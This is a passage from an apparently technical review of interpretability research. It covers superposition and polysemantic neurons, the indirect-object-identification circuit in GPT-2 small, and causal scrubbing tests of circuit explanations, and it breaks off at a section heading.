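Each feature in the triangle has a capacity of 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3, and the three add up to the two available dimensions. The best allocation gives capacity to whichever feature would reduce the loss most, until the marginal gains are equal or a feature has a full dimension. The team could solve for this allocation exactly in their own toy model, which estimates a weighted sum of squared features. The most important features get a whole dimension each, the least important get nothing, and those in between share dimensions.

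Sharing occurs only if the features' kurtosis, which is high for a variable that is usually near 0 and occasionally large, exceeds the normal distribution's value of 3. If k is the kurtosis and λ the importance that earns a full dimension, a feature of importance v shares when

2λ/(k − 1) < v < λ

At a kurtosis of 21, for example, features share when their importance is between a tenth of λ and λ.

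This mostly refines the account by Elhage and colleagues, but it also predicts that architecture affects how many features each neuron mixes. In Anthropic's model, features often formed small separate groups, so with suitable axes each neuron would mix only a few features. In the Redwood model, all the features that shared dimensions formed one large group, so a neuron would mix many of them whatever the axes.

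Neurons can also mix features when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. If two features lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features. Scherlis and colleagues mention this possibility but don't study it. If it explains the mixing, a researcher could undo the mixing by rotating the axes and would need no more directions than there are neurons, so an overcomplete dictionary would be unnecessary.

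Lecomte and colleagues (2023) studied networks with at least as many neurons as features and proposed that some polysemanticity arises by accident. Shi and colleagues describe the mechanism as follows. The random starting weights can push several features towards the same neuron, and noise or a training penalty that favours sparse activity can then keep them there. If this is common, polysemantic neurons should appear even in layers with more neurons than features, and widening a layer would not reliably remove them. Lecomte and colleagues demonstrated the effect in simplified settings and observed it in trained models.

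Training loss can also be lower when a neuron responds to several features, which is why Bricken and colleagues gave up on the first remedy. In their example, a model has one neuron, which either fires or does not, and exactly one of four features is present at a time. Each feature calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only on feature A, the model predicts correctly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.7, so the polysemantic neuron is better even without superposition.

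Several of these accounts could apply to the same layer, but they have different consequences for dictionary learning. A dictionary with more directions than neurons makes sense if the layer represents more features than it has neurons. Under other accounts, a rotation might be enough to make the neurons readable, or readable neurons might be unattainable because mixing features lowers the loss.

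### Evidence from language models

Elhage and colleagues argued that their results fitted what researchers had already seen in real networks, though they did not measure superposition in one. In InceptionV1, for example, polysemantic neurons become more common in later layers, where features are more specific and therefore rarer. The first MLP layer of a transformer is also highly polysemantic, and its neurons may have to separate rare cases such as "die" in English and "die" in German. They still called it "very unclear" what would generalise to real networks, and had particular doubts about the geometric patterns.

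Gurnee and colleagues provided more direct evidence in their 2023 probing study. The summed activations of three polysemantic early-layer neurons almost perfectly distinguished one compound word from other word pairs that shared one of its tokens. Superposition predicts this because the three neurons share a feature but differ in their other meanings. But Gurnee and colleagues did not try to show that the layer held more features than neurons, and Shi and colleagues note that the compound word could itself be a combination of finer features.

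Later evidence for superposition comes from model size. If a network spreads many directions evenly through m dimensions, the squared overlap between two of them averages about 1/m, so doubling the width should roughly halve the error from interference. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) develops this prediction in toy models and compares it with the losses of open language models of different widths. The fit is good enough to support a connection between superposition and loss. However, according to Shi and colleagues, the analysis treats every vocabulary token as a feature and examines only the matrix that produces the model's output. It provides little evidence about the MLP layers, where researchers had trouble interpreting neurons.

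Those layers also have to compute new features, which is harder to demonstrate than storage. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. The network outperformed a baseline that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, and they concluded that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. A year later, Bhagat and colleagues found that the task included an unintended linear mixing of the features, and that the network's advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing.

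Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained the network on a version of the task without the mixing. With the usual squared error, it handled half the features and ignored the others. When they raised the error to the fourth power instead, which penalises large errors much more heavily, the network spread each feature over five to seven neurons, and each neuron handled ten to twelve features. So small networks can learn to compute in superposition, but whether they do depends on the loss. It is still uncertain how often language models do the same.

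Some apparent polysemanticity may come from how researchers count meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examines individual MLP neurons and argues that shared word forms distort the usual measures. A neuron that fires on "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money would seem to mix two concepts, even if it only tracks the word. Shared word forms could explain some of these cases, but not a neuron that responds to both citations and Korean.

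There is good evidence that superposition occurs, but much less that it accounts for most unreadable neurons. The readable features that dictionary learning later produced do not prove superposition. The survey by Shi and colleagues cites a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues, in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. The survey also reports that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition and how much from rotation or accidents of training.

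### The assumption that features are directions

The team built the toy model so that each feature is a direction. The linear representation hypothesis is the separate claim that language models also represent features this way. Elhage and colleagues gave several reasons to believe it. Most of a network's computation is matrix multiplication, and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in a single step if the feature is a direction, but not if it is encoded in a more complicated way. Researchers had also found meaningful directions, most famously in word embeddings, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near "queen".

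The hypothesis that features are directions is difficult to refute because it depends on what counts as a feature. Bricken and colleagues mention an apparent counterexample from Li and colleagues, whose features did not seem to be directions. Nanda and colleagues then defined the features differently and found that they were directions. This supports the hypothesis, but it also means that anyone who fails to find a direction can always suspect that they chose the wrong feature.

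Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) questioned whether directions are the basic unit in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*. If a feature were a direction, multiplying a layer's activations by a constant should change the feature's intensity but not its meaning. But when they scaled up an image classifier's activations for a picture of a cougar, the network labeled it a cheetah. The larger values pushed neurons in later layers across their thresholds, which changed the directions in those layers.

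Their alternative starts from the idea that each ReLU neuron divides the space of inputs into two parts, one where it is on and one where it is off. Two neurons in the same layer can divide the space into four regions, and a large number of neurons divide it into many more flat-sided regions, called polytopes. Within one polytope, no neuron switches on or off, so the network is a single linear map plus a constant, and a direction there can have a stable meaning.

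The proposal predicts that a polysemantic direction should pass through several monosemantic groups of polytopes, that the boundaries between polytopes should be denser where meaning changes, and that polytopes should show where a feature's direction stops being valid. Black and colleagues reported support for the first two predictions in experiments on image classifiers and language models. But the number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and the researchers acknowledged that polytopes are far harder to reason about than directions. They suggested that the view of features as directions might need only some modifications.

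More recent exceptions come from language models. In 2025, Engels and colleagues reported that some models arrange days of the week and months of the year in a circle, which takes two dimensions. Patching those two dimensions changed the models' answers on two tasks, so the circle, or something within it, affects behaviour. Shi and colleagues point out that several correlated one-dimensional features could also form a circle when a layer compresses them. They also cite a 2026 case in which a model represents a count along a curve, which a dictionary can only approximate with a series of separate directions.

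Sharkey and colleagues distinguish the weak claim that networks represent some concepts as directions from the strong claim that they represent all concepts this way, and they report counterexamples to the strong claim. Superposition requires only the weak claim, because a network can pack many linear features together and still represent other things differently. But a dictionary of single directions could list every feature only if something close to the strong claim were true.

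## Tracing one circuit by hand: indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

Researchers studying attention heads could set aside the problem of unreadable neurons. In November 2022, Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research described how GPT-2 small chooses between two names at the end of a sentence. To their knowledge, their work was the largest attempt until then to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour of a language model from input to output. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) call the result the most studied language model circuit. The Redwood team found a readable algorithm but ran into most of the difficulties that later made people doubt hand-built circuit analysis.

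### The task

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end in "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives something, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. John is the subject and appears twice. A person can solve the task by choosing the name that appears only once.

The team built its sentences from 15 templates, most of which describe two people at some place, one giving the other an object. They filled these in with 100 English first names and a short list of places and objects, all one token long, and used both orders of the two names in the first clause. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 between the right name and the wrong one, or odds of about 35 to 1. It ranked the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

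The model assigned the right name an average probability of only 49%, because other words can also follow "gave a drink to". The logit difference excludes those words and doesn't capture how the model predicts that a name will come next.

The experiments also needed sentences in which the model could not solve the task. For these, the team kept the templates, and so the grammar, but used three different names, as in "When Lucy and Paul went to the store, Anna gave a drink to". Because no name repeats, there is no single right answer.

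### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching replaces a head's output for every later part of the model. If the answer changes, the researcher cannot tell whether the head affected the output directly or worked through another head. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these routes. To measure the direct effect of head A on a later head B, they did the following:

1. They ran the model on the original sentence and on the matching three-name sentence, and saved the activations from both runs.
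2. They ran the original sentence again with A's output from the three-name sentence, and held every other head at its original output. This blocks any route from A to B that passes through a third head.
3. They recorded what B would have computed from its altered input in this run.
4. They ran the original sentence one last time, gave B the recorded value, and let everything after B recalculate normally.
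5. They measured the change in the logit difference, averaged over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

Researchers can record B's query, key or value vectors to find out whether A changes where B attends or what information B carries. They can also use the model's final output instead of B to measure A's direct effect on the logits. The MLPs are recalculated in the second step, so an effect that counts as direct may still have passed through them.

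### Backward from the answer

The team started at the logits and worked back towards the input. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting from 0) sharply lowered the logit difference. From the final position, these heads attend mainly to "Mary", and the more strongly they attend to a name, the more they raise its logit.

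This suggested that the heads copy whichever name they attend to. To test this on names in general, the team took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP, multiplied it by a head's value and output matrices and then the unembedding matrix, and checked whether the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. For these three heads, it was more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The team called the three the name mover heads.

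The team then looked for what makes the name movers attend to Mary instead of John. The value vectors seemed only to copy the name, and the key vectors at Mary's position probably held little about the task, since her name comes before John's is repeated and information in GPT-2 only flows forward. So the team turned to the queries, where path patching identified four heads in layers 7 and 8. When they patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They named the four heads S-inhibition heads, with S for subject.

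The S-inhibition heads mostly attend to the second "John". They appear to send the name movers two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about which position to avoid. The team separated the two by patching in outputs from altered sentences:

| Position signal | Name signal | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 3.55 |
| Correct | Random name | 2.45 |
| Correct | Reversed | 1.77 |
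| Reversed | Correct | −0.99 |
| Reversed | Random name | −1.96 |
| Reversed | Reversed | −3.16 |

A reversed signal tells the name movers to avoid Mary. Reversing the position alone was enough to make the model prefer John on average, while reversing the name alone was not. The results roughly follow

logit difference ≈ 2.31 · position + 0.99 · name

where each signal counts as 1 if correct and −1 if reversed, and a random name counts as 0. Lengthening the start of the sentence barely changed the logit difference, so the position signal probably encodes the distance between the two mentions of John. The team did not establish how.

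The S-inhibition heads carry information about the first "John" while attending to the second, so earlier heads must have moved that information. Path patching into their values found four more heads. Two of them, which the team called duplicate token heads, attend from the second "John" to the first. The other two attend to the token just after the first "John", as the induction heads in Anthropic's small transformers would. These two depend on two previous-token heads. A separate search through the S-inhibition heads' keys added one duplicate token head and two induction heads with less distinct attention patterns.

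Patching the duplicate token and induction heads with an altered position signal lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads. Patching in a different name at the same position had less than 8% of that effect, so these heads supply the position signal and very little of the name signal. In this circuit, the induction heads' output points to John's first mention rather than copying the next token, so a researcher who assumed that these heads do the same job everywhere would have misread the circuit.

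Wang and colleagues summarised the whole as a three-step algorithm:

1. Find the names in the sentence: Mary, John, John.
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once.
3. Output the name that is left.

The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, two of which do not fit neatly into the algorithm:

| Class | Number of heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about "John" to the position after his first mention |
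| Duplicate token | 3 | Signal that "John" has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 4 | Produce a similar signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy a name when the name movers are missing |

The circuit includes 18% of the model's 144 heads, but each head counts only at particular tokens. When counted by pairs of head and token position, the circuit contains 1.1% of the total. In the abstract they submitted to the ICLR 2023 conference, Wang and colleagues reported 28 heads, also in seven classes.

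### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The evidence for each head came from a separate experiment, so the team also needed to test the circuit as a whole. They mean-ablated every head outside the circuit, using averages over the three-name sentences. F(C) is the average logit difference when only circuit C is left intact, and F(M) is the average logit difference for the full model.

**Faithfulness** requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small, so that the circuit performs about as well as the model. The gap was 0.46, or 13% of the model's score of 3.56. The paper's best-known figure, that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance, comes from this gap.

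A faithful circuit can still omit half the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical subcircuits, either of which can solve the task. A researcher who finds only one will measure perfect faithfulness. She can detect the omission by removing that subcircuit from both her explanation and the full model, because the explanation will then fail while the model still solves the task with the other subcircuit.

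**Completeness** generalises this test. For every set K of components in the circuit, the incompleteness score

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so the team sampled them in three ways. Randomly chosen sets gave low scores, as did removing one whole class of heads at a time. The third method built up K one head at a time, each time drawing a random batch of heads and adding the one with the greatest effect on the score. This greedy search found sets with scores up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference (the match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence).

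The circuit therefore failed its hardest test, and the failures were hard to learn from. One of the sets combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head, and the team could not say what such a mixture revealed about the missing parts.

**Minimality** requires every component to matter. For each head v, there should be some set K such that removing v along with K gives a clearly different result from removing K alone:

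|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

Every head passed, with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference. That threshold is low, and some heads only just met it. Two of the backup heads changed the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41.

As a baseline, the team tested a smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads and only the clearest members of the other classes. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, so a researcher relying on faithfulness alone would have preferred it. But removing random sets of heads or whole classes showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete, which is good evidence that the extra heads belong in the explanation. Under the greedy search, though, the two circuits had similarly large incompleteness scores.

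### How much the 87% depends on the method

Miller and colleagues repeated the faithfulness test with other reasonable ablation choices. Wang and colleagues had defined their circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model does. Scores fell when they replaced activations with those from another sentence instead of an average, and also when they ablated at every token position. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below 0%.

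The circuit's score also depends on whether one averages before or after dividing its logit difference by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 1 and 7, and the circuit's are 2 and 4. Averaging first gives 3 for the circuit and 4 for the model, so the score is 75%. Dividing first gives 200% and 57%, which average about 129%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by dividing first.

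They also found that scores varied widely between individual sentences. On many sentences the circuit overshot the model or fell short of it, but these errors offset each other, so the two matched on average. An explanation of how the model chooses a name ought to hold for most sentences, but the test the circuit had passed measured only the average.

Zero ablation and mean ablation in effect set different tasks, and Miller and colleagues do not conclude that either is correct. Zero ablation also removes the information the model uses to work out that a name should come next, so a circuit has to include that step to pass. Mean ablation leaves this information in place and tests only the choice of name. Circuit size also depends on the faithfulness target. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), a standard model needed about 4,000 connections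 to reach 90% faithfulness on this task and 16,000 to reach 95%.

### What made the work slow and the result partial

An early choice of ablation had misled the team. At first they replaced a head's output with its average over ordinary IOI sentences. The repeated name differs from sentence to sentence, so averaging removed it, but every IOI sentence repeats some name, and the average still carried that information. Ablating the duplicate token and induction heads therefore had little effect, which made them look unimportant. The team might easily have published a circuit without these heads, but they found the problem and switched to averages over the three-name sentences, in which no name repeats.

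The team removed all three name movers, expecting the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they ran path patching again without them, heads that had contributed little before were now copying the name. They counted eight as backup heads, those that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, a cutoff they described as arbitrary. Four of these behave much like name movers. The other four are more varied, and one of them attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's score.

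A small effect from an ablation therefore doesn't prove that a head is unimportant. To find every backup, a researcher has to keep removing heads and searching again, and the circuit she finds depends on which heads she has already removed.

The team suspected that the backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so could reward redundancy. That explanation is uncertain because GPT-Neo, a model of similar size, also seems to have some backup heads, and a participant in the online discussion *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo* recalled that its developers had trained it without dropout.

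The two negative name movers were just as puzzling, because they attend to "Mary" and then lower its score. Without them, the circuit's logit difference rises to 4.07, above the full model's. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads make the model less confident, which reduces its training loss when it is wrong.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) gave a fuller explanation of one of the two, head 10.7, by studying it on general web text. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends back to that word and lowers its score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the score of "love", which makes "war" more likely. In an IOI sentence, the name movers predict "Mary", which has also appeared before, so the head lowers its score even though it is the right answer.

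To measure how much this mechanism explains, the researchers removed everything else the head does. This preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. They still could not say exactly when the head suppresses a word or by how much. A whole paper had only partly described the role of one of the 26 heads across ordinary text.

Copy suppression also accounts for some of the compensation. When the name movers are removed, the negative heads have no prediction of "Mary" to suppress, so they lower its logit less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the model's self-repair on this task to the two negative heads. The backup heads compensate through a different mechanism.

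The MLPs remained unexplained. In a preliminary check, Wang and colleagues found that ablating any single MLP layer except the first did little harm. Ablating all the MLP layers after the first together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the model preferred the wrong name. These later MLPs clearly matter as a group, but the circuit diagram includes none of them and the paper does not explain what they do. The problem of unreadable neurons remained in the part of the model that the team had not chosen to explain.

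Other models may rely on MLPs even more heavily. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda relays a suggestion from Conmy, one of the paper's authors, to study GPT-Neo next, which he says performs the task by combining MLPs. In GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads with direct effects on the logits, but some of them attended to neither name.

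The team also had limited time for checks and did not examine the duplicate token heads' weights to see whether these heads really compare tokens. They could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

### Prompts that fool the model

If the model rules out John because his name repeats, then repeating Mary's name should cause more errors. The team tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses. The model then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7% on the ordinary sentences, and the mean logit difference dropped from 3.55 to 1.23.

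To check whether the added length alone caused this, the team ran a control version in which the inserted sentence mentioned John instead. The model chose the wrong name 0.4% of the time, less often than usual. This supports the claim that the model relies on detecting repetition, and the prediction concerned sentences that the team had not used to find the circuit.

This result is weaker evidence for the details of the circuit. Someone who knew the second step of the three-step algorithm could have thought of the same trick without ever seeing the 26 heads, and the team admitted that with enough effort they could have found these prompts without the circuit. The circuit also does not fully explain the model's behaviour on these prompts. With the extra sentence, the S-inhibition heads also attend to Mary's second mention, which never happens in the sentences the team had analysed. The model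 still chose correctly about three-quarters of the time, whereas an algorithm that discards every repeated name would have no name left to choose.

### A task chosen to be easy

The team called its approach "streetlight interpretability", after the habit of searching where the light is good. They had picked IOI largely because the task seemed to have discrete steps, which they expected a model to carry out with discrete components. Sentences for the task were also easy to generate and to alter in controlled ways. The team warned that IOI is probably weak evidence of how hard interpretability is in general, and suspected that most language model behaviours consist of huge numbers of loose associations spread across many components.

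Even this task may not have a single circuit. The logit difference varied between sentences, with a standard deviation of about 40%, and the team had no good explanation. They thought it likely that the model handles each template slightly differently and that they had found whatever was most active on average.

A later paper, *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, suggests that the core logic requires little machinery. Adhikari (2026) trained tiny transformers on a symbolic version of the task. Each input consists of a start marker, two names, a repeat of one of them and a marker that prompts the answer. With six names, there are 60 possible inputs.

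A one-layer model with a single head narrowed the answer down to the two names but split its probability equally between them. With two heads and no MLP, the model solved the task perfectly. Adhikari found that the first head mostly adds the two names together, while the second mostly writes the right name minus the wrong one. If r is the direction for the right name and w the direction for the wrong one, the sum is roughly

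(r + w) + (r − w) = 2r

so the wrong name cancels out.

This shows that choosing the unrepeated name does not by itself require 26 heads or several layers. Adhikari argues that large models may have more complicated circuits because they learn many tasks at once. But the result does not show that GPT-2 small uses this method, or that Wang and colleagues included unnecessary heads. GPT-2 small learned from ordinary text, where names appear at varying distances and in many constructions, and its heads are also used for other tasks. Every training batch for Adhikari's model contained all 60 inputs, so its perfect score does not show how it would handle new ones. Adhikari did not study longer or more varied sentences, and does not know when they would require something closer to the larger circuit.

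### Objections and the case for success

The programme chairs of ICLR, which published the paper in 2023, asked for a more critical discussion of its limitations and told the team to justify or tone down claims that reviewers found overstated. One reviewer objected that the paper defined the task as ending the sentence with "Mary", while its main measure only tested whether the model preferred "Mary" to "John". The same reviewer questioned the use of average logit differences, which let overshoots and undershoots on different sentences cancel. The circuit looks much worse if one averages the size of its error on each sentence instead. Miller and colleagues later documented this weakness in more detail.

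The work can still reasonably be called a success. Nanda thought it was "maybe the third example of a well understood circuit in a real model". Most detailed circuit analysis at the time dealt with toy models trained on artificial problems. Wang and colleagues showed that patching could find a working subgraph in a model trained on ordinary text, which had been unclear before. They also reported the backup heads, the negative heads and the failed completeness test in full, which gave other researchers specific problems to work on.

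Restricting the study to one kind of sentence also let researchers partly avoid the problem of polysemanticity. A head or neuron may do many unrelated things across all text, but only some of them matter on IOI sentences, so a researcher can explain its part in the task without listing the rest. But each explanation covered only the chosen sentences, and researchers had to repeat much of the search for each new behaviour.

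Redwood's researchers had seen that averaging a head's output during ablation could hide the head's importance, because the average left some information in place. They developed causal scrubbing to remove this information more thoroughly, and on that stricter test the IOI circuit recovered much less of the model's behaviour.

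## Testing circuit explanations with causal scrubbing

Before causal scrubbing, research groups usually devised a separate test for each result, which made it hard to compare explanations. In December 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* proposed a general test. Researchers state their explanation precisely, work out which changes to the model's activations shouldn't hurt its performance if the explanation is right, make as many of those changes as possible at once, and check whether the model still performs as well. The team hoped a standard test would let bigger groups of researchers work on bigger models, with less reliance on individual judgement.

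### From an explanation to a set of swaps

A hypothesis in causal scrubbing consists of two graphs and a matching between them. One graph describes the model's actual computation, and its nodes are pieces of the network, such as the output of one attention head. The other describes the proposed explanation, and its nodes are usually simple properties of the input. The matching pairs each node of the explanation with a node of the model. Under the hypothesis, any unmatched part of the model is irrelevant to the behaviour.

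The matching determines only which inputs are interchangeable at each node, not which activation stands for which value. For example, if a head is supposed to represent whether a name has occurred before, its activations on any two sentences with a repeated name should be interchangeable.

Redwood Research illustrates this with a model that receives three numbers. Parts A, B and C of the model feed into part D. Under the hypothesis, A represents whether the first number is greater than 3, B whether the second is, and D whether at least one of them is. Part C and the third number are irrelevant. For the input (5, 6, 7), the test could go as follows:

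1. At least one of the first two numbers is greater than 3, so the researchers randomly choose another input for which this is also true, such as (8, 0, 4).
2. They work backwards from this new input. Its first number is greater than 3, so A can take its activation from any input with that property, such as (9, 1, 2). Its second number is not, so B can take its activation from (1, 2, 6).
3. C can take its activation from any input at all.
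4. A is supposed to depend only on the first number, so it receives the 9 together with a second and third number from yet another random input. B gets the same treatment.
5. The researchers compute D from these mismatched parts and compare the model's output with the correct answer for (5, 6, 7).

The output now depends on the original numbers only through the property that D is supposed to represent. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as well as before. If A also uses the third number, some of these mixtures will lead to wrong answers. The researchers repeat the procedure with many inputs and average the results.

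By calling a component irrelevant, the team meant that its activation carries no information about the right answer. The model might still fail without the component, since later components may rely on its usual range of values. The team therefore replaced its activation with one from a random input, which removes the information but keeps the usual range.

Replacing a component's output with its average also removes the normal variation, which can mislead. Suppose a model has a backup component that takes over when the main one becomes inactive. If a researcher replaces the main component's output with its average, the backup may take over, and the main component will look unnecessary. If she replaces it with a normal-looking output from a different input, the backup may stay inactive and performance will fall. The backup heads in GPT-2 small suggest that this problem can occur in real models.

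### Loss recovered

To turn the result into a score, the team compared the scrubbed model with the original model and with a baseline:

loss recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − model loss)

Suppose the baseline has a loss of 4.0, the original model 2.0 and the scrubbed model 3.2. The original model's loss is 2.0 below the baseline and the scrubbed model's is 0.8 below, so the explanation recovers 40% of the loss. A perfect explanation scores 100%. The score is negative if the scrubbed model does worse than the baseline, and above 100% if it does better than the original model.

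The score depends heavily on the baseline. If the baseline had a loss of 8.0 instead of 4.0, the same explanation would score 4.8 / 6.0, or 80%. Percentages are therefore comparable only if their baselines are similar, and the two main studies from Redwood used dissimilar baselines.

### Balanced parentheses

One study examined a small transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The string "(())" is balanced, but "())(" is not, even though it has as many opening as closing parentheses. The model has three layers with two attention heads each and is almost always right.

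Redwood Research had already examined this model by hand and believed that two of its heads check whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, while a third checks whether the nesting depth ever becomes negative. This high-level account recovered 93% of the loss. The score fell to 88% when the team specified in more detail how the first two heads get their information, to 84% when it did so for the third head instead, and to 72% when it did so for all three.

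The 72% figure overstates how well the hypothesis explains the model, because it is measured against a baseline with a very high loss. The team shuffled the correct labels for this baseline, since they wanted to explain why the model makes the particular guesses it does. A confident model makes many confident mistakes on shuffled labels, so the baseline loss was 4.30, compared with 0.0003 for the model itself. Under the most detailed hypothesis, the scrubbed model had a loss of 1.22, which is worse than the loss of about 0.69 (ln 2) from giving every string a 50% chance of being balanced. The scrubbed model still classified 82% of the strings correctly, but most of the strings were unbalanced, so always answering "unbalanced" would also have worked fairly well.

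The team concluded that they had missed some of the paths information takes through the model or had not quite identified the features it uses, even though the model was tiny, its task had an exact solution, and they had studied it before.

### Induction heads

The second study, *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, tested the best-known circuit in language models. It examined a two-layer transformer without MLPs, whose second layer had two heads that looked like induction heads. It evaluated the model on web text, but only at tokens where induction tends to help predict the next token. Replacing the two heads' outputs with their outputs on an unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. An explanation's score is the share of this 0.053 gap that it recovers.

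According to the standard account, an induction head's query depends only on the current token, its key only on the output of the previous-token head, and its value only on the token that the head copies into the prediction.

The researchers tested each of these claims separately and then all of them together. The account of the values held up well, at 90%, but the account of the queries recovered only 51%. Together, the three claims recovered 35%. They then revised the hypothesis four times:

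| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also includes the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Queries and keys can use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads work without restriction | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Three of those heads simplified in the queries, the keys as in the third row | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

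The first revision accounted for many first-layer heads attending partly to the current token, which changes that token's representation in a predictable way. The second allowed the induction heads to match several tokens at once, so that a match on two tokens in a row counts for more than a match on one. The third came from noticing that some first-layer heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token, a pattern that disappears in an average. The score rose to 91% when these heads and the previous-token head ran normally, but this version explained much less about what they do. The last version treats three of the heads as if they attended only to the current token. The team preferred it, although it scored slightly lower, because it is more specific.

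The results show that in this model the usual explanation leaves out most of what makes the heads useful on these tokens, although the heads may still continue repeated patterns. This was not entirely news to specialists. When the team described the first experiment to some of the researchers who wrote Anthropic's paper on induction heads, their guesses at the score were roughly right.

### The indirect object circuit

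Alexandre Variengien, who co-wrote the indirect object identification paper, later applied causal scrubbing to its circuit and posted the results as a comment rather than a full study. He took the replacement activations from sentences with the same template but random names. Only the 26 heads in the circuit kept their original information, and only along the routes in the circuit diagram. All the MLPs could still carry information along those routes, because the original paper had not tried to explain the MLPs.

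On average, the scrubbed model kept 50% of the original logit difference, with a standard deviation across sentences of 57 percentage points. In a second experiment, Variengien kept only the direct interactions between heads inside the circuit, so the MLPs could no longer pass information from one head to the next. The average fell to 22%, with a standard deviation of 64 points.

The values vary so much that the averages are poor predictors of the result for any one sentence. If the values followed a normal distribution, the scrubbed model would prefer the wrong name on about one sentence in five in the first experiment and on more than one in three in the second.

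The original test, which replaced the other heads with averages, had given 87%. Not all of the drop to 50% is evidence against the circuit. Miller and colleagues later found that using activations from another sentence instead of an average generally lowers this circuit's score, and Variengien had also restricted the routes between heads. The further drop to 22% is more informative because the kind of replacement stayed the same, and it suggests that the MLPs between the heads contribute a good deal to performance on the task.

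### Why each refinement took more work

A low score shows that an explanation is missing something but doesn't identify what. With the induction heads, the Redwood Research team could see that the queries were the weakest part. To find out why, they had to go back to the attention patterns, look for behavior they had overlooked, and turn each finding into a new hypothesis. The test made this cycle faster and more reliable, though people still had to come up with every revision. The team believed that reaching such a precise hypothesis would have been much harder without the test.

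The explanations also became harder to understand. The standard account of induction fits into two sentences. The version that scored 86% adds a match over three tokens, the average effects of all the first-layer heads, and special treatment for three of them. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* mostly specifies which routes through the model carry important information, not what the information means. The paper acknowledges that its hypotheses are neither fully specific nor fully understandable to a person, and it does not write them out as formal graphs because this would have been cumbersome.

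A researcher can always raise the score by claiming less. If she claims that every part of the model matters in every respect, the test allows no swaps and she scores 100% without explaining anything. As she adds claims about what each part does, the test allows more swaps and the score tends to fall, as it did with the parentheses. The score is therefore useful only alongside a measure of how specific the explanation is, which the team did not offer.

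Polysemantic neurons add to the work. In the toy model by Scherlis and colleagues, one neuron can represent two features, x₁ and x₂, by computing

(c·x₁ + d·x₂)² = c²·x₁² + d²·x₂² + 2cd·x₁·x₂

The first two terms carry what the model needs, and the last is interference. To test this explanation, a researcher replaces the interference term with its value on another randomly chosen input. The errors then fall on different inputs but stay about the same size on average, so a correct explanation passes. But the explanation needs a separate term for every feature, which makes it roughly as large as the model would be if each feature had its own neuron. The researcher also has to know the features beforehand, because causal scrubbing can check a proposed list of features but can't produce one.

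The amount of computation can also grow quickly, because the procedure follows every route from the output back to the input separately. If ten layers each have two relevant components, and each component depends on both components in the layer before, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 routes. The most detailed hypothesis about the parentheses combined up to 51 different inputs in a single run. In a reply to a comment, Redwood Research confirmed that the computation can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation and said that there had been several efforts to fix this.

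### How a wrong explanation can pass

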